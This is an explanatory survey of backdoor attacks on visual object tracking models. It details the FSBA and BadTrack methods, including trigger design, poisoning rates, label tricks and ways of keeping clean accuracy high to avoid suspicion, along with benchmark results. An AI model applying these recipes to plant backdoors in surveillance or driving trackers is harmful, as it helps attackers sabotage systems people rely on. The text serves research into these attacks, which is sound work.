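# Backdoors in Visual Object Tracking and Video Detection Pipelines

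## How video trackers work and what a backdoor in one is

Visual object tracking means following an object through the frames of a video. Surveillance systems, self-driving cars, drones and robots rely on it. Modern trackers are neural networks, and many people who deploy one download public datasets and pre-trained networks, or pay someone else to run the training. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Few-Shot Backdoor Attacks on Visual Object Tracking* that these shortcuts hide the training process from the user and so give attackers a chance to plant a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker adds to a model during training. The model works normally until a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the trigger, appears in its input.

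Most research on backdoors concerns models that classify single images. In video, an attacker may have to show the trigger in every frame or in only one, and a mistake in one frame may disappear in the next or cause errors in all the frames that follow. Which of these happens depends largely on how the tracker passes information from frame to frame.

### Following one object

A single-object tracker receives a box around one object in the first frame and reports a box around that object in every later frame. It gets no other description of the object, which can be a car, a sheep or a football. Chen (2026), in *Rethinking Generic Object Tracking Toward Human-Level Perceptual Intelligence*, notes that the object's category may never have occurred in training.

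SiamFC, the tracker that Bertinetto, Valmadre and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Fully-Convolutional Siamese Networks for Object Tracking*, has the procedure in its barest form:

1. In the first frame, the software cuts out the object with some of its surroundings and resizes the crop to 127 by 127 pixels. This is the template.
2. In the next frame, it cuts out a larger crop at the same scale, 255 by 255 pixels, centred on the object's last known position. This is the search region.
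3. One network converts both crops into grids of features, 6 by 6 for the template and 22 by 22 for the search region. The tracker slides the small grid over the large one and computes a similarity at each of the 17 by 17 possible positions. The result is the score map.
4. The highest score marks the new position. One cell of the map corresponds to eight pixels of the crop, so a peak three cells to the right of the centre moves the box 24 pixels to the right. (The real system interpolates the map for a finer reading, and tries five sizes to see whether the object has grown or shrunk.)
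5. The new box fixes the centre of the next search region, and the tracker returns to step 2.

In symbols, with $z$ for the template, $x$ for the search region, $\varphi$ for the network and $\star$ for the sliding comparison, the score map is

$$f(z,x) = \varphi(z) \star \varphi(x) + b,$$

where $b$ is a constant.

Step 5 matters most to an attacker because it makes each frame's output part of the next frame's input. SiamFC's cropping rule gives a square object a search region about four times as wide as the object, so an object 50 pixels wide gets a region about 200 pixels wide. If the predicted box drifts more than 125 pixels sideways from the object, the next crop misses the object entirely. A box that drifts 20 pixels per frame passes that limit in seven frames. The score map still has a highest point, so the tracker keeps reporting a box, now around something else.

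SiamFC computes the template's features once, from the first frame, and never changes them. Bertinetto and colleagues tried simple ways of updating them and gained little. As long as the object is still somewhere in the crop, the tracker compares each new frame with the original template and can correct a small error. A trigger in a search region directly disturbs one frame, and affects later frames only if the box has moved far enough, whereas a trigger in the template is part of every comparison until the end of the video.

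Bertinetto and colleagues train SiamFC without the loop, using pairs of crops from two frames of the same video, both centred on the object. Each cell of the score map gets a label, $+1$ if it lies close to the object's centre and $-1$ otherwise, and training pushes the scores towards those labels. SiamFC therefore learns to tell an object from the background around it, but is not trained to recover from its own mistakes.

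Later Siamese trackers keep this structure and add a second output. In *SiamFC++* (2019), for example, a classification branch scores candidate positions and a regression branch predicts the extent of the bounding box.

### Siamese trackers, transformers and trackers that keep learning

A Siamese tracker, SiamFC included, processes template and search region separately, with the same network, and compares them afterwards. Ye, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Feature Learning and Relation Modeling for Tracking*, object that the features of the search region then come out the same whatever the tracker is supposed to be following. Their alternative, OSTrack, is a transformer, a network in which every piece of the input can draw on every other piece through an operation known as attention. OSTrack cuts both crops into small patches, turns each patch into a vector, joins the two lists and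 runs them through a single network. In each layer, the patches of the search region receive the update

$$W_{xz}V_z + W_{xx}V_x .$$

Here $V_z$ and $V_x$ hold the contents of the template and search patches, and the weights $W$ measure how strongly a search patch responds to each patch. The first term carries information from the template into the search region. A matching pair of terms carries information from the search region into the template, so the template's features change with every frame even though its pixels stay the same.

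OSTrack also discards search patches at three points in the network. Each time, it keeps the 70% of remaining patches most similar to the patch at the centre of the template, so about a third are left at the end. It again outputs a score map, whose peak gives the position, along with a width and a height. As before, the next search region depends on the last box.

Newer trackers are much more accurate. On LaSOT, a standard set of test videos, Ye and colleagues list a score of 33.6 out of 100 for SiamFC, 49.6 for the later Siamese tracker SiamRPN++ and 71.1 for the larger version of OSTrack. According to *Context-Aware Token Pruning and Discriminative Selective Attention for Transformer Tracking* (2025), trackers like OSTrack had nearly displaced those built on convolutional networks, such as SiamFC, by 2025. An attack that works on SiamFC may not work on these newer trackers, and researchers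 would need to test it on both kinds to find out.

Other trackers keep learning during the video. *Learning Multi-Domain Convolutional Neural Networks for Visual Tracking* (Nam and Han, 2015) describes MDNet, which draws 256 candidate boxes around the object's last position in every frame and classifies each as object or background. If the best candidate scores above 0.5, MDNet stores crops that largely overlap its estimated box as examples of the object, and crops from further away as examples of background. It retrains its last layers on these examples every ten frames, and immediately when the score drops below 0.5. MDNet is slow as a result, and Nam and Han report about one frame per second, compared with 58 or more for SiamFC. Because MDNet trains on its own estimates, a wrong box can affect the network's weights as well as the position of the next crop.

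Several transformer trackers keep their weights fixed but occasionally replace a stored template. *Learning to Track from Privileged Target Appearances* (2026) describes STARK and MixFormer as refreshing their templates from confident predictions. Confidence is a weak safeguard against a backdoor because an attacker can train a model to be confidently wrong. Even without an attacker, unreliable updates can cause errors to accumulate, which Chen counts among the lasting weaknesses of trackers. In principle, updating the template could help the defender by removing a trigger that was present only in the first frame, or help the attacker by adding one that appeared later in the video.

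### Tracking many objects and labelling whole clips

Nobody draws a box around each passer-by on a street camera, so multi-object tracking starts with a detector, a network that finds every pedestrian or vehicle in a frame. Wang, Man and colleagues (2025) describe the usual pipeline in *Physical ID-Transfer Attacks against Multi-Object Tracking via Adversarial Trajectory*. The detector returns boxes, and a motion model, usually a Kalman filter, predicts the current position of each object already on record. A matching algorithm then pairs new boxes with existing tracks to minimize the total mismatch, a step called data association. Mismatch can mean poor overlap between the predicted and detected boxes, a difference in appearance, or both. To compare appearance, a re-identification (re-ID) network turns each crop into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar-looking images.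 Mukhtar (2023), in *Transformer Network for Multi-Person Tracking and Re-Identification in Unconstrained Environment*, observes that the two networks have conflicting goals, because a detector has to ignore the differences between people and a re-ID network has to bring them out. The detector in this pipeline processes each frame independently, so one bad frame does not change where it searches next. The list of tracks persists between frames, with their identity numbers, predicted motions and stored appearances.

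A video recogniser has a simpler job. It takes a whole clip, often a few dozen frames, and returns one label, such as "running" or "opening a door". The network combines information across frames as well as within them, because some actions look alike in any single frame. It returns no box, and its output for one clip does not affect its input for the next. An attacker has to consider how much of the clip must carry the trigger. The only earlier backdoor on a video model that Li and colleagues knew of, an attack on a classifier, needed the trigger in every frame.

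### What a backdoor is

A backdoor is easiest to understand in an image classifier. Suppose a company trains a network to recognise traffic signs from 10,000 labelled photographs. An attacker picks 500 of them, pastes a small black-and-white square onto each, and changes the label to "speed limit". Because training lowers the average error over the whole set, the network learns to read signs from the 9,500 untouched photographs and also learns to associate the square with "speed limit", since the square is the only feature that reliably goes with that label in the other 500. The finished model reads ordinary signs correctly and passes the company's tests, but it classifies a stop sign with the square on it as a speed limit sign.

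This is the recipe of BadNets, an early attack on image classifiers by Gu and colleagues. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the attacker replaces an image $x$ with

$$G(x;t) = (1-\lambda)\otimes x + \lambda\otimes t,$$

where $t$ is the trigger, $\lambda$ is a mask with the value 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere, and $\otimes$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker also swaps the true label for a target label $y_t$. In the example the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker alters, is 5%. Because the labels of those images are now false, this is dirty-label poisoning. Clean-label poisoning leaves every annotation correct and changes only the pixels. The usual measure of such an attack is its success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor has its intended effect. For video that number means little until one knows whether it counts frames,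 clips or tracks.

Attackers differ in how much they control. Li and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole training procedure, including the data and algorithm, and then hands over the finished model. This can happen when a user outsources training or downloads a pre-trained tracker from an untrustworthy site. Such a training-controlled attack can use any loss function, and the victim need never see the poisoned images. In *BadTrack*, Huang, Yu and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter training videos and annotations but knows nothing about the model, loss or algorithm, while the victim trains in the normal way. This kind of poison-only attack needs just a contaminated dataset, but the victim has the poisoned files and can inspect them. Poison-only attacks are also harder in tracking because the training software cuts the crops and labels parts of them as object or background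 during training. The attacker cannot set those labels directly and has to arrange the frames and boxes so that the software produces misleading training examples.

Backdoors are easy to confuse with adversarial perturbations, which are changes to an input that make an honestly trained model fail. To find a perturbation, an attacker typically runs an optimisation against the model for each new input. A backdoor's trigger is prepared in advance and works on any input. Huang and colleagues consider this an advantage in tracking, where a new optimisation for every frame may be too slow to keep up with the video. However, some adversarial perturbations also work across many images, and the BadTrack paper cites one against trackers that alters only the first frame. The firmer distinction is that an attacker deliberately puts a backdoor into the model, whereas an adversarial perturbation exploits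 weaknesses left by ordinary training.

### Why the recipe does not transfer directly to trackers

The traffic-sign attack needs a target label, but a tracker has no list of classes to choose one from. It only distinguishes the object in the template from everything else, and that object changes with every video. The trigger therefore has to work on objects that never appeared in the training data.

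A tracker's output is also a box, with a position and a size. An attacker might be content for the box to end up anywhere except on the object, which makes the attack untargeted, or might want it in a particular place, which makes it targeted. Li and colleagues give a formal definition for the untargeted case. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the tracking error, $\mathcal{V}$ a video, $\mathcal{B}$ its true boxes and $f(\cdot;\hat\theta)$ the backdoored tracker. The attack meets their standard if, on average over videos,

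$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(f(\mathcal{V};\hat\theta),\mathcal{B}) \le \beta$$

and

$$\mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(f(G(\mathcal{V};t);\hat\theta),\mathcal{B}) \ge \mathbb{E}\,\mathcal{L}(f(\mathcal{V};\hat\theta),\mathcal{B}) + \alpha .$$

The first condition keeps the error on clean videos below $\beta$ to avoid suspicion. The second requires the trigger to raise the error by at least $\alpha$. Neither condition specifies where the predicted box should go, so a targeted attack needs a separate measure, such as the overlap between the predicted box and the one the attacker wanted. The definition also doesn't specify how many frames carry the trigger.

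The number of triggered frames matters because a tracker starts each search from its previous prediction, so an error in one frame carries into the next, whereas a classifier processes each photograph independently. A few triggered frames may be enough to make the tracker lose the object permanently. They may also be harmless if the predicted box stays close enough to the object for the tracker to find it again by matching the template.

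### Measuring tracking, and measuring its failure

The two standard scores come from Wu, Lim and Yang (2013), in *Online Object Tracking*. Precision is the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within 20 pixels of the true centre. Wu and colleagues explain that the average distance would be misleading because the predicted box can be anywhere once a tracker has lost its object. The other score is based on overlap, which is the area the predicted and true boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Overlap ranges from 0 for boxes that do not touch to 1 for a perfect match.

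Take a true box of 100 by 100 pixels and a predicted box of the same size that slides off to the right over five frames:

| Shift (pixels) | Shared area | Combined area | Overlap | Centre within 20 pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1.00 | yes |
| 10 | 9,000 | 11,000 | 0.82 | yes |
| 25 | 7,500 | 12,500 | 0.60 | no |
| 50 | 5,000 | 15,000 | 0.33 | no |
| 120 | 0 | 20,000 | 0.00 | no |

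Precision is two frames in five, or 40%. The success rate depends on how much overlap is required. Three frames in five succeed at a threshold of 0.5, but only two do at 0.75. To avoid choosing a threshold, Wu and colleagues plot the success rate for every threshold from 0 to 1 and take the area under the curve, or AUC. The AUC equals the average overlap because a frame with an overlap of 0.6, for example, succeeds at every threshold below 0.6 and so adds 0.6 to the total. Here the AUC is 0.55, or 55 on the 0-to-100 scale that most papers use.

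An attack paper should also report these scores for a tracker without a backdoor, with and without the trigger in the video. A patch stuck on an object hides part of it, which may by itself cause some of the drop.

Three benchmarks recur in the attack papers:

- OTB100 has 100 test videos of everyday scenes, about 590 frames long on average.
- GOT-10k, by Huang, Zhao and Huang (2018), in *GOT-10k*, has some 10,000 short videos, and apart from people its 420 test videos show only kinds of object that are absent from the training videos.
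- LaSOT, by Fan, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *LaSOT*, has 1,550 videos with an average length of about 2,500 frames, in which objects often leave the picture and come back.

Video length affects how bad an attack looks. A tracker that loses its object at frame 50 and never recovers fails on about two-thirds of an average-length GOT-10k test video (149 frames), but on 98% of an average-length LaSOT video.

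## Losing the target after a trigger in the first frame: the few-shot attack of 2022

Li and colleagues presented the few-shot backdoor attack (FSBA), the first backdoor attack on a single-object tracker, at ICLR 2022. The attacker controls the training, hands over the finished tracker, and can later make it lose an object by showing a small black-and-white square on that object in the first frame. On the OTB100 videos, this cuts the precision of a backdoored SiamFC++ tracker from 84.0% to 25.5%, even though all later frames are clean.

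Li and colleagues first tried the more obvious approach of adapting BadNets to trackers. It worked on SiamFC but hardly at all on SiamFC++, and diagnosing that failure led them to FSBA.

### Flipping the labels

The branch-oriented backdoor attack (BOBA) pastes the trigger onto the crops of a tenth of the training samples and reverses all their labels, so that +1 marks the background and −1 the object. A tracker that learns from these samples should give the background high scores and the object low scores whenever the trigger appears. BOBA adds the following loss to the usual one:

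$$\mathcal{L}_p = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_s|}\sum_{\mathcal{D}_s}\big[\mathcal{L}(G(x;t),z,b,-y)+\mathcal{L}(x,G(z;t),b,-y)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_s$ is the set of poisoned samples, $x$ the search region, $z$ the template, $b$ the true box, $y$ the labels, and $G(\cdot\,;t)$ the operation that pastes in the trigger. The first term puts the trigger only in the search region and the second puts it only in the template, so a trigger in either place should set off the backdoor.

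With the trigger in only the first frame, BOBA lowered precision on OTB100 from 72.7% to 11.4% for SiamFC, from 76.9% to 35.7% for SiamRPN++, and from 79.7% to 77.5% for SiamFC++. The same patch lowered the precision of a normally trained SiamFC++ by more, from 84.4% to 80.9%, so BOBA had not really given SiamFC++ a backdoor.

Li and colleagues blame the number of output branches. SiamFC has only a score map, and reversing it moves the box directly. SiamRPN++ also has a regression branch, which BOBA does not attack. *SiamFC++* describes a third branch, which rates the quality of each candidate. Its training target is 1 at the centre of the object and falls towards the edges, and the tracker selects the position where the classification score times the quality score is highest. Suppose the trigger lowers the classification score to 0.4 on the object and raises it to 0.6 on a patch of background,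 while the quality scores stay at 0.9 and 0.3. The products are 0.36 and 0.18, so the tracker still selects the object.

Their measurements are consistent with this explanation. They compared each branch's loss on frames with and without the trigger. In SiamFC++ under BOBA, the gap for the classification branch was 0.43, compared with 0.02 in a normally trained tracker, so the flipped labels had some effect there. The gaps for regression and quality were 0.031 and 0.004, slightly smaller than in the normally trained tracker.

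They also followed how the features changed during training. A shared network, the backbone, turns each crop into features that all branches use. In SiamFC, the features of triggered and clean crops moved apart as BOBA's loss fell. In the other two trackers, the loss fell just as steadily, but the features stayed about as close as before or moved closer together. The flipped labels had apparently changed only the layers near the classification output in those two trackers.

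The three trackers also differ in their backbones and training schedules. SiamFC++'s schedule freezes the backbone's convolutional layers for the first 10 of 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and then unfreezes only two stages, which limits how much the shared features can change. This can't fully explain the result on SiamFC++, because FSBA works on the tracker under the same schedule.

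### Pushing the features apart

FSBA leaves the labels alone and attacks the backbone. Li and colleagues define a feature loss,

$$\mathcal{L}_f(x,z) = d\big(\varphi(x),\,\varphi(G(x;t))\big) + d\big(\varphi(z),\,\varphi(G(z;t))\big),$$

where $\varphi$ is the backbone and $d$ adds up the absolute differences between two sets of features. The first term measures how far the trigger moves the features of the search region, and the second does the same for the template. Training alternates between two kinds of update:

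1. On a randomly chosen 10% of the training samples, the attacker computes the features with and without the trigger and adjusts the backbone to make $\mathcal{L}_f$ larger.
2. On clean samples, the attacker adjusts the whole tracker in the normal way to make the tracking loss smaller.

The first kind of update uses half the normal learning rate for SiamFC++, a quarter for SiamFC and a tenth for SiamRPN++. Without the second kind, the backbone could satisfy the feature loss by producing useless features for every input.

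A small example shows why a tracker fails when a trigger moves the template's features away from the object's. Suppose each feature is a pair of numbers, and the tracker scores a region by multiplying its numbers by the template's corresponding numbers and adding the products. The template has the features (1, 0), the object in the next frame has (1, 0), and a fence beside it has (0, 1). The object scores 1 and the fence scores 0. If the trigger shifts the template's features to (0.2, 1.5), the object scores 0.2 and the fence scores 1.5, so the tracker moves its box to the fence.

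The attack is untargeted. $\mathcal{L}_f$ rewards a large shift in any direction, so it does not favor the fence. In another video, the highest score might fall on a passer-by or, by luck, stay on the object.

Every branch depends on the backbone, so FSBA disturbs all of them. In SiamFC++, the trigger produced a gap of 0.54 in the regression loss and 0.075 in the quality loss, each more than fifteen times the corresponding gap under BOBA.

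### How many frames the attacker needs

Li and colleagues tested two ways of showing the trigger. In one-shot mode it appears only in the first frame, and in few-shot mode it appears in the first 10% of frames. They set its area to 1% of the search region. Under SiamFC's cropping rule, the search region is about four times as wide as a square object, so the trigger is a visible square in the middle of the object, covering about 16% of it.

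Few-shot mode lowers the precision of SiamFC++ on OTB100 to 16.3%, further than one-shot mode does. The table gives the AUC for all three trackers on three benchmarks. "Normal" means a tracker without a backdoor, run on clean videos.

| Benchmark | Tracker | Normal | FSBA, no trigger | FSBA, one-shot | FSBA, few-shot | BOBA, one-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTB100 | SiamFC | 58.9 | 57.8 | 10.2 | 6.5 | 9.5 |
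| OTB100 | SiamRPN++ | 63.2 | 55.7 | 12.8 | 6.8 | 21.0 |
| OTB100 | SiamFC++ | 64.1 | 62.7 | 18.8 | 10.7 | 57.8 |
| GOT-10k | SiamFC | 53.9 | 51.0 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 21.2 |
| GOT-10k | SiamRPN++ | 67.4 | 54.2 | 18.3 | 16.6 | 22.1 |
| GOT-10k | SiamFC++ | 72.2 | 70.5 | 35.8 | 13.3 | 66.7 |
| LaSOT | SiamFC | 33.2 | 31.4 | 10.8 | 8.6 | 12.7 |
| LaSOT | SiamRPN++ | 48.8 | 38.4 | 7.4 | 5.6 | 10.9 |
| LaSOT | SiamFC++ | 51.4 | 49.3 | 16.4 | 5.6 | 43.1 |

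FSBA is hardly better than BOBA on SiamFC, where BOBA's flipped labels already work. FSBA outperforms BOBA mainly on the newer trackers, especially SiamFC++.

One triggered frame causes most of the damage in nearly every case in the table. The clearest exception is SiamFC++ on GOT-10k, which keeps half of its clean AUC in one-shot mode. Its success rate, the share of frames with an overlap above 0.5, falls from 85.0% to 37.9% in one-shot mode and to 11.1% in few-shot mode. The GOT-10k videos in this test average only 100 frames, so a box that slowly drifts off its object may still overlap it for much of the video. Video length is not the only factor, because SiamFC++ keeps about the same fraction of its AUC on OTB100 as on the much longer LaSOT videos.

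The number of frames showing the trigger in a "few-shot" attack also varies widely between datasets. A tenth of an average video is about 10 frames on GOT-10k, 59 on OTB100 and 250 on LaSOT. At 30 frames per second, 250 frames would keep the trigger in view for more than eight seconds.

Li and colleagues found that larger triggers, up to 4% of the search region, worked better, and that trigger size made almost no difference to tracking on clean videos. Putting the trigger in the first 5% of frames instead of 10% was enough to bring tracking scores below 20% in most cases. A second trigger pattern gave almost the same one-shot precision (25.7%).

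More training data weakened the attack somewhat. Li and colleagues trained their main SiamFC++ on two public datasets. When they added GOT-10k, the tracker's precision under the one-shot attack rose from 25.5% to 29.3%, and when they also added LaSOT, it reached 32.2%. Under the few-shot attack, precision rose from 16.3% to 29.0% and then 29.8%, so with the larger training sets the extra triggered frames lowered precision by only 0.3 and 2.4 percentage points.

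### Why one frame is enough

FSBA has no step designed to make the effect last, and it trains on separate crops, as SiamFC ordinarily does. Li and colleagues explain the one-shot result by comparing tracking to a first-order Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the current one. They argue that the tracker crops each frame using its result from the previous frame. The more the trigger disturbs one frame, the longer the disturbance should last, and the fewer triggered frames the attacker should need.

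To check this, they trained SiamFC trackers with different poisoning rates and compared the feature loss with the precision on OTB100:

| Poisoning rate | Feature loss | Precision, no trigger | Precision, one-shot | Precision, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.39 | 79.2 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| 2% | 0.51 | 79.3 | 63.8 | 55.6 |
| 4% | 1.04 | 79.0 | 31.3 | 19.4 |
| 6% | 1.69 | 75.8 | 19.2 | 11.0 |
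| 8% | 4.27 | 77.7 | 12.5 | 9.6 |
| 10% | 8.46 | 76.0 | 11.1 | 7.9 |

Precision under attack falls as the feature loss rises, with most of the drop occurring as the loss climbs from 0.5 to 1.7. A further fivefold increase lowers one-shot precision by only eight points. Snapshots from a single training run show the same pattern. After 5 epochs the feature loss was 0.95 and one-shot precision was 27.7%. After 30 epochs the loss had risen to 8.47 and precision had fallen to 11.2%.

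The numbers support a link between feature loss and one-shot success, but they don't show that the link works the way Li and colleagues suggest. In these trackers only the search region comes from the previous result, while the template stays fixed, as Li and colleagues themselves note when they describe the attack. One step of tracking is therefore

$$b_k = F(b_{k-1}, I_k, z),$$

where $b_k$ is the box in frame $k$, $I_k$ is the image and $z$ is the template. In one-shot mode, the first box $b_1$ is correct because the user supplies it. The second image is clean. The second search region is in the right place, since it is centred on $b_1$. The only thing the trigger has changed is $z$, so a first-frame trigger can do its initial damage only through the template.

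The tracker then compares every later frame with the triggered template. This would harm even a tracker that ignored its previous box and searched the whole frame every time. Its results would also get worse as the feature loss grew, so the results in the table fit both explanations. $\mathcal{L}_f$ doesn't separate them either, because it adds the shift in the template to the shift in the search region.

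The tracker's dependence on the previous box still makes recovery harder once the box has moved off the object. Bertinetto and colleagues add a penalty to SiamFC's score map that lowers the scores of positions far from the centre of the search region. In the second frame this helps the tracker keep the object, which is still close to the centre. After the box has jumped to something else, the object is off-centre, if it is still in the search region at all, and the penalty lowers its score.

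In *Cooling-Shrinking Attack*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2020) used faint adversarial noise, without any backdoor, to make SiamRPN++ lose its object. In one of their examples, the tracker found the object again only when it happened to return to its earlier position.

A cleaner test would leave the template untouched and put the trigger only in later frames. Li and colleagues report no tracking scores for that case, but they show heat maps of the pixels that most influenced SiamFC++'s output in a video of a basketball player. The backdoored tracker's attention moved away from the player when the trigger was in only the template or only the search region, and moved to the trigger itself when it was in both.

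BadTrack comes closest to the missing test. It kept the template clean and added the trigger to later frames. The tracker, OSTrack, usually lost the object while the trigger was visible and usually found it again afterwards if the search region still contained it. BadTrack tested a different backdoor in a different kind of tracker, so it is not a proper control for FSBA, but it suggests that a moved search region often does only temporary damage when the template is clean.

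Comparing the two modes of FSBA shows roughly how much triggered search regions add to the effect of a triggered template. For SiamFC++ on OTB100, precision falls by 68 points in few-shot mode, and the first frame alone accounts for 58 of them. On GOT-10k, the success rate falls by 74 points, and the first frame accounts for 47. The template seems to cause most of the drop, though search regions seem to contribute more in short videos.

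How the search region contributes is less clear. Li and colleagues suspect that few-shot mode works so well because the tracker looks only at the trigger when both crops contain it. But the trigger sits in the middle of the object, so a box drawn tightly around the trigger would have roughly the right centre and count as precise. The damage may come a little later, when the trigger disappears and the template no longer matches anything in view.

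### What losing the object looks like

Li and colleagues describe five kinds of behaviour in SiamFC++ after a first-frame trigger. Sometimes the attack fails and the predicted box stays on the target. When it succeeds, the box moves to a different object, grows far larger than the target, or shrinks to a small part of it. In the fifth kind, the tracker follows the wrong object for a while and then returns to the right one. They attribute these recoveries to chance, for example when the target moves back into the predicted box. They don't report how often each behaviour occurs.

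On OTB100, the centre of the tracker's box was more than 20 pixels off in about three-quarters of the frames, so in most frames the box had moved off the object's centre, though it may also have changed size. Growing or shrinking in place was therefore not the usual failure, since that would have reduced overlap sharply but left precision high. A box with the same centre as the object but twice as wide and twice as tall has an overlap of only 0.25 and still counts as precise, as does a box half as wide and half as tall.

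But a shrunken box can cause the tracker to lose the object because, as Yan and colleagues point out, most modern trackers scale the search region to the size of the last box. For example, an object 50 pixels wide might have a search region 200 pixels wide. If the predicted box shrinks to 25 pixels, the next search region is only 100 pixels wide, and the object is completely outside it after moving 75 pixels to the side instead of 125. A swollen box enlarges the search region, so the object has to move farther to leave it.

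Shrinking was also the main failure in the physical test. Li and colleagues printed the trigger, stuck it on an iPad and on a person, and filmed each with a smartphone. The backdoored SiamFC++ drew boxes much smaller than the true ones in both videos, and in the iPad video the box ended up on the wrong object. The test shows that the trigger can still work after being printed and filmed. But it covered two objects, the researchers reported no scores, and the patch was on the object during filming, so the test provides little evidence about whether one triggered frame would be enough outside the laboratory.

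### What the attack costs

Li and colleagues regard good performance on clean videos as more important than hiding the trigger, because good performance tempts people to download the model. FSBA does well by that standard on SiamFC++, whose success rate on clean GOT-10k videos drops only from 86.2% to 85.0%. It does less well on SiamRPN++, whose success rate on the same videos drops from 78.2% to 63.5%. SiamRPN++ also loses about ten points of AUC on LaSOT and more than five points of precision on OTB100.

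Anyone who compared this SiamRPN++ with a normally trained copy would notice the difference, though they might suspect poor training before a backdoor. Huang and colleagues make the loss one of their main points when they compare FSBA with BadTrack. Li and colleagues don't explain why the loss is so much larger for SiamRPN++ than for the others. This may be because SiamRPN++ uses features from several layers of its backbone, and FSBA pushes the features apart in all of them.

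An attacker might reduce the loss in clean precision by lowering the poisoning rate. In the SiamFC experiments, a rate of 4% kept clean precision within 0.3 points of normal while cutting one-shot precision to 31.3%. But clean precision was higher at 8% than at 6%, so differences of a point or two may be noise. Li and colleagues did not publish the same comparison for SiamRPN++, where it would matter most.

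FSBA also requires control of the training code, because an attacker can't add a feature loss by altering a dataset. In *TSBA*, Zhang, Pu and colleagues criticise earlier attacks on trackers for this requirement and for untargeted effects like FSBA's. But FSBA's backdoor largely survived the defences that Li and colleagues tried, including fine-tuning on clean data.

It is also unclear how far the method extends beyond Siamese trackers. Huang and colleagues argue that it cannot be applied to transformer trackers such as OSTrack, because the feature loss needs the separate features that a Siamese network computes for each crop. OSTrack mixes the two crops from the first layer onwards, so the template has no separate features for the loss to push away. An attacker might define a similar loss on the mixed features, but Huang and colleagues compared the two attacks only on SiamRPN++.

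## Teaching a tracker that the trigger is background: BadTrack

BadTrack (Huang et al., NeurIPS 2023) plants a backdoor by altering only the training data. The attacker pastes a small chequered square beside the object in 10% of the training frames and leaves every annotation correct. A tracker trained on these frames works normally until the same square appears on the object it is following, then usually moves its box elsewhere. On LaSOT, the AUC of a backdoored OSTrack falls from 68.9 to 17.5.

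That score comes from a test with the trigger in every frame after the first. The attack is much weaker when fewer frames contain the trigger, because the tracker often finds its object again once the trigger disappears.

### How one training frame becomes many examples

The annotator of a tracking dataset draws one box per frame, and the training software turns that box into many smaller examples. SiamRPN++, like SiamFC, trains on pairs of crops centred on the object. For an object of width $w$ and height $h$, Huang and colleagues give the sides of the two square crops as

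$$a_z=\sqrt{\left(w+\tfrac{w+h}{2}\right)\left(h+\tfrac{w+h}{2}\right)},\qquad a_x = 2a_z .$$

For an object 60 pixels wide and 80 pixels tall, $(w+h)/2$ is 70. The template side is $\sqrt{130\times150}$, or about 140 pixels, and the search region is about 279 pixels wide.

The software then spreads candidate boxes over the search region and labels each one by its overlap with the true box. *SiamMan* (2019), which describes a tracker of the same family, labels a candidate positive if the overlap exceeds 0.6 and negative if it is below 0.3. Negatives far outnumber positives, so the software usually keeps only a sample. The tracker in *Siamese Box Adaptive Network for Visual Tracking* (2020) learns from at most 16 positive and 48 negative candidates per pair of crops.

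OSTrack has no candidate boxes, so Huang and colleagues use patches of the search region as the examples. Patches inside the template's area count as positive and all others as negative. The template's side is $2\sqrt{wh}$, or 139 pixels for the same object, and the search region is again twice as wide as the template.

A direct copy of BadNets would paste the trigger onto some of these examples and change their labels to negative. A poison-only attacker can't do that, so they have to put the trigger somewhere in the original frame where the software will label it negative.

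| Trigger's position in the training frame | What the software does with it | What the tracker can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the search region | Crops it away | Nothing |
| On the object | Includes it in the template and mostly in positive examples | The trigger belongs to the object |
| In the search region, clear of the object | Leaves it out of the template and includes it only in negative examples | The trigger is background |

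BadTrack places the trigger outside the object. The four possible positions are directly above, below, left and right of the object, each midway between the edge of the template crop and the edge of the search region. The trigger's side is 15% of $\sqrt{wh}$.

For the 60 by 80 pixel object, the trigger is about 10 pixels wide and its centre is 105 pixels from the object's centre. A positive example must overlap the object by more than 0.6, so it extends at most 70 pixels sideways or 93 pixels up or down from the object's centre. It cannot reach the trigger, which begins at about 99 pixels.

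Some of the poisoned data is probably wasted. *SiamRPN++* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2019) found that the tracker learns properly only if the object often appears off-centre in the search region during training, and recommends random shifts of up to 64 pixels in the 255-pixel crop. Shifts in this range would put the centre of the trigger outside the crop about a quarter of the time.

This is clean-label poisoning, because the annotations stay correct. Huang and colleagues also tested a dirty-label version, where the attacker puts the trigger in the middle of the object and moves the annotated box to one of the four spots beside it. In the example, the false box is 105 pixels away and doesn't touch the object. The software then labels the triggered object as background and a piece of scenery as the object.

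Huang and colleagues expect the clean-label version to pass inspection more easily, because people who check a tracking dataset look mainly at the boxes. But one frame in ten has a visible chequered square beside the object, and they did not try to hide the square.

The 10% poisoning rate also applies to the whole training set, which for SiamRPN++ combines four public datasets. An attacker who controlled only one of them would have to poison a larger share of it to reach the same overall rate. Huang and colleagues tried rates from 2% to 30% and found that higher rates generally strengthened the attack, but that rates above 20% harmed tracking on clean videos.

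### Why the trigger moves onto the object

At test time, the attacker puts the trigger in the centre of the object. The tracker has learned to associate the trigger with background, so it gives the object a lower score. A trigger beside the object would achieve nothing, because the tracker would correctly classify that spot as background. Unlike BadTrack, BadNets keeps its trigger in the same position during training and testing.

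Every tracking video has a background, whatever the object is, so "background" can also serve as the target label that a tracker otherwise lacks.

Huang and colleagues leave the first frame clean and put the trigger in all later frames, so the template shows the object as it normally looks. In the later frames, the object's resemblance to the template raises its score, but the trigger lowers it.

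Whether the trigger moves the tracker's box to another object depends on what else is in view. Suppose a racing car normally scores 0.9 and the trigger lowers that to 0.4. If a similar car nearby scores 0.6, the box moves to that car. If the only alternative is empty track with a score of 0.1, the box stays on the original car.

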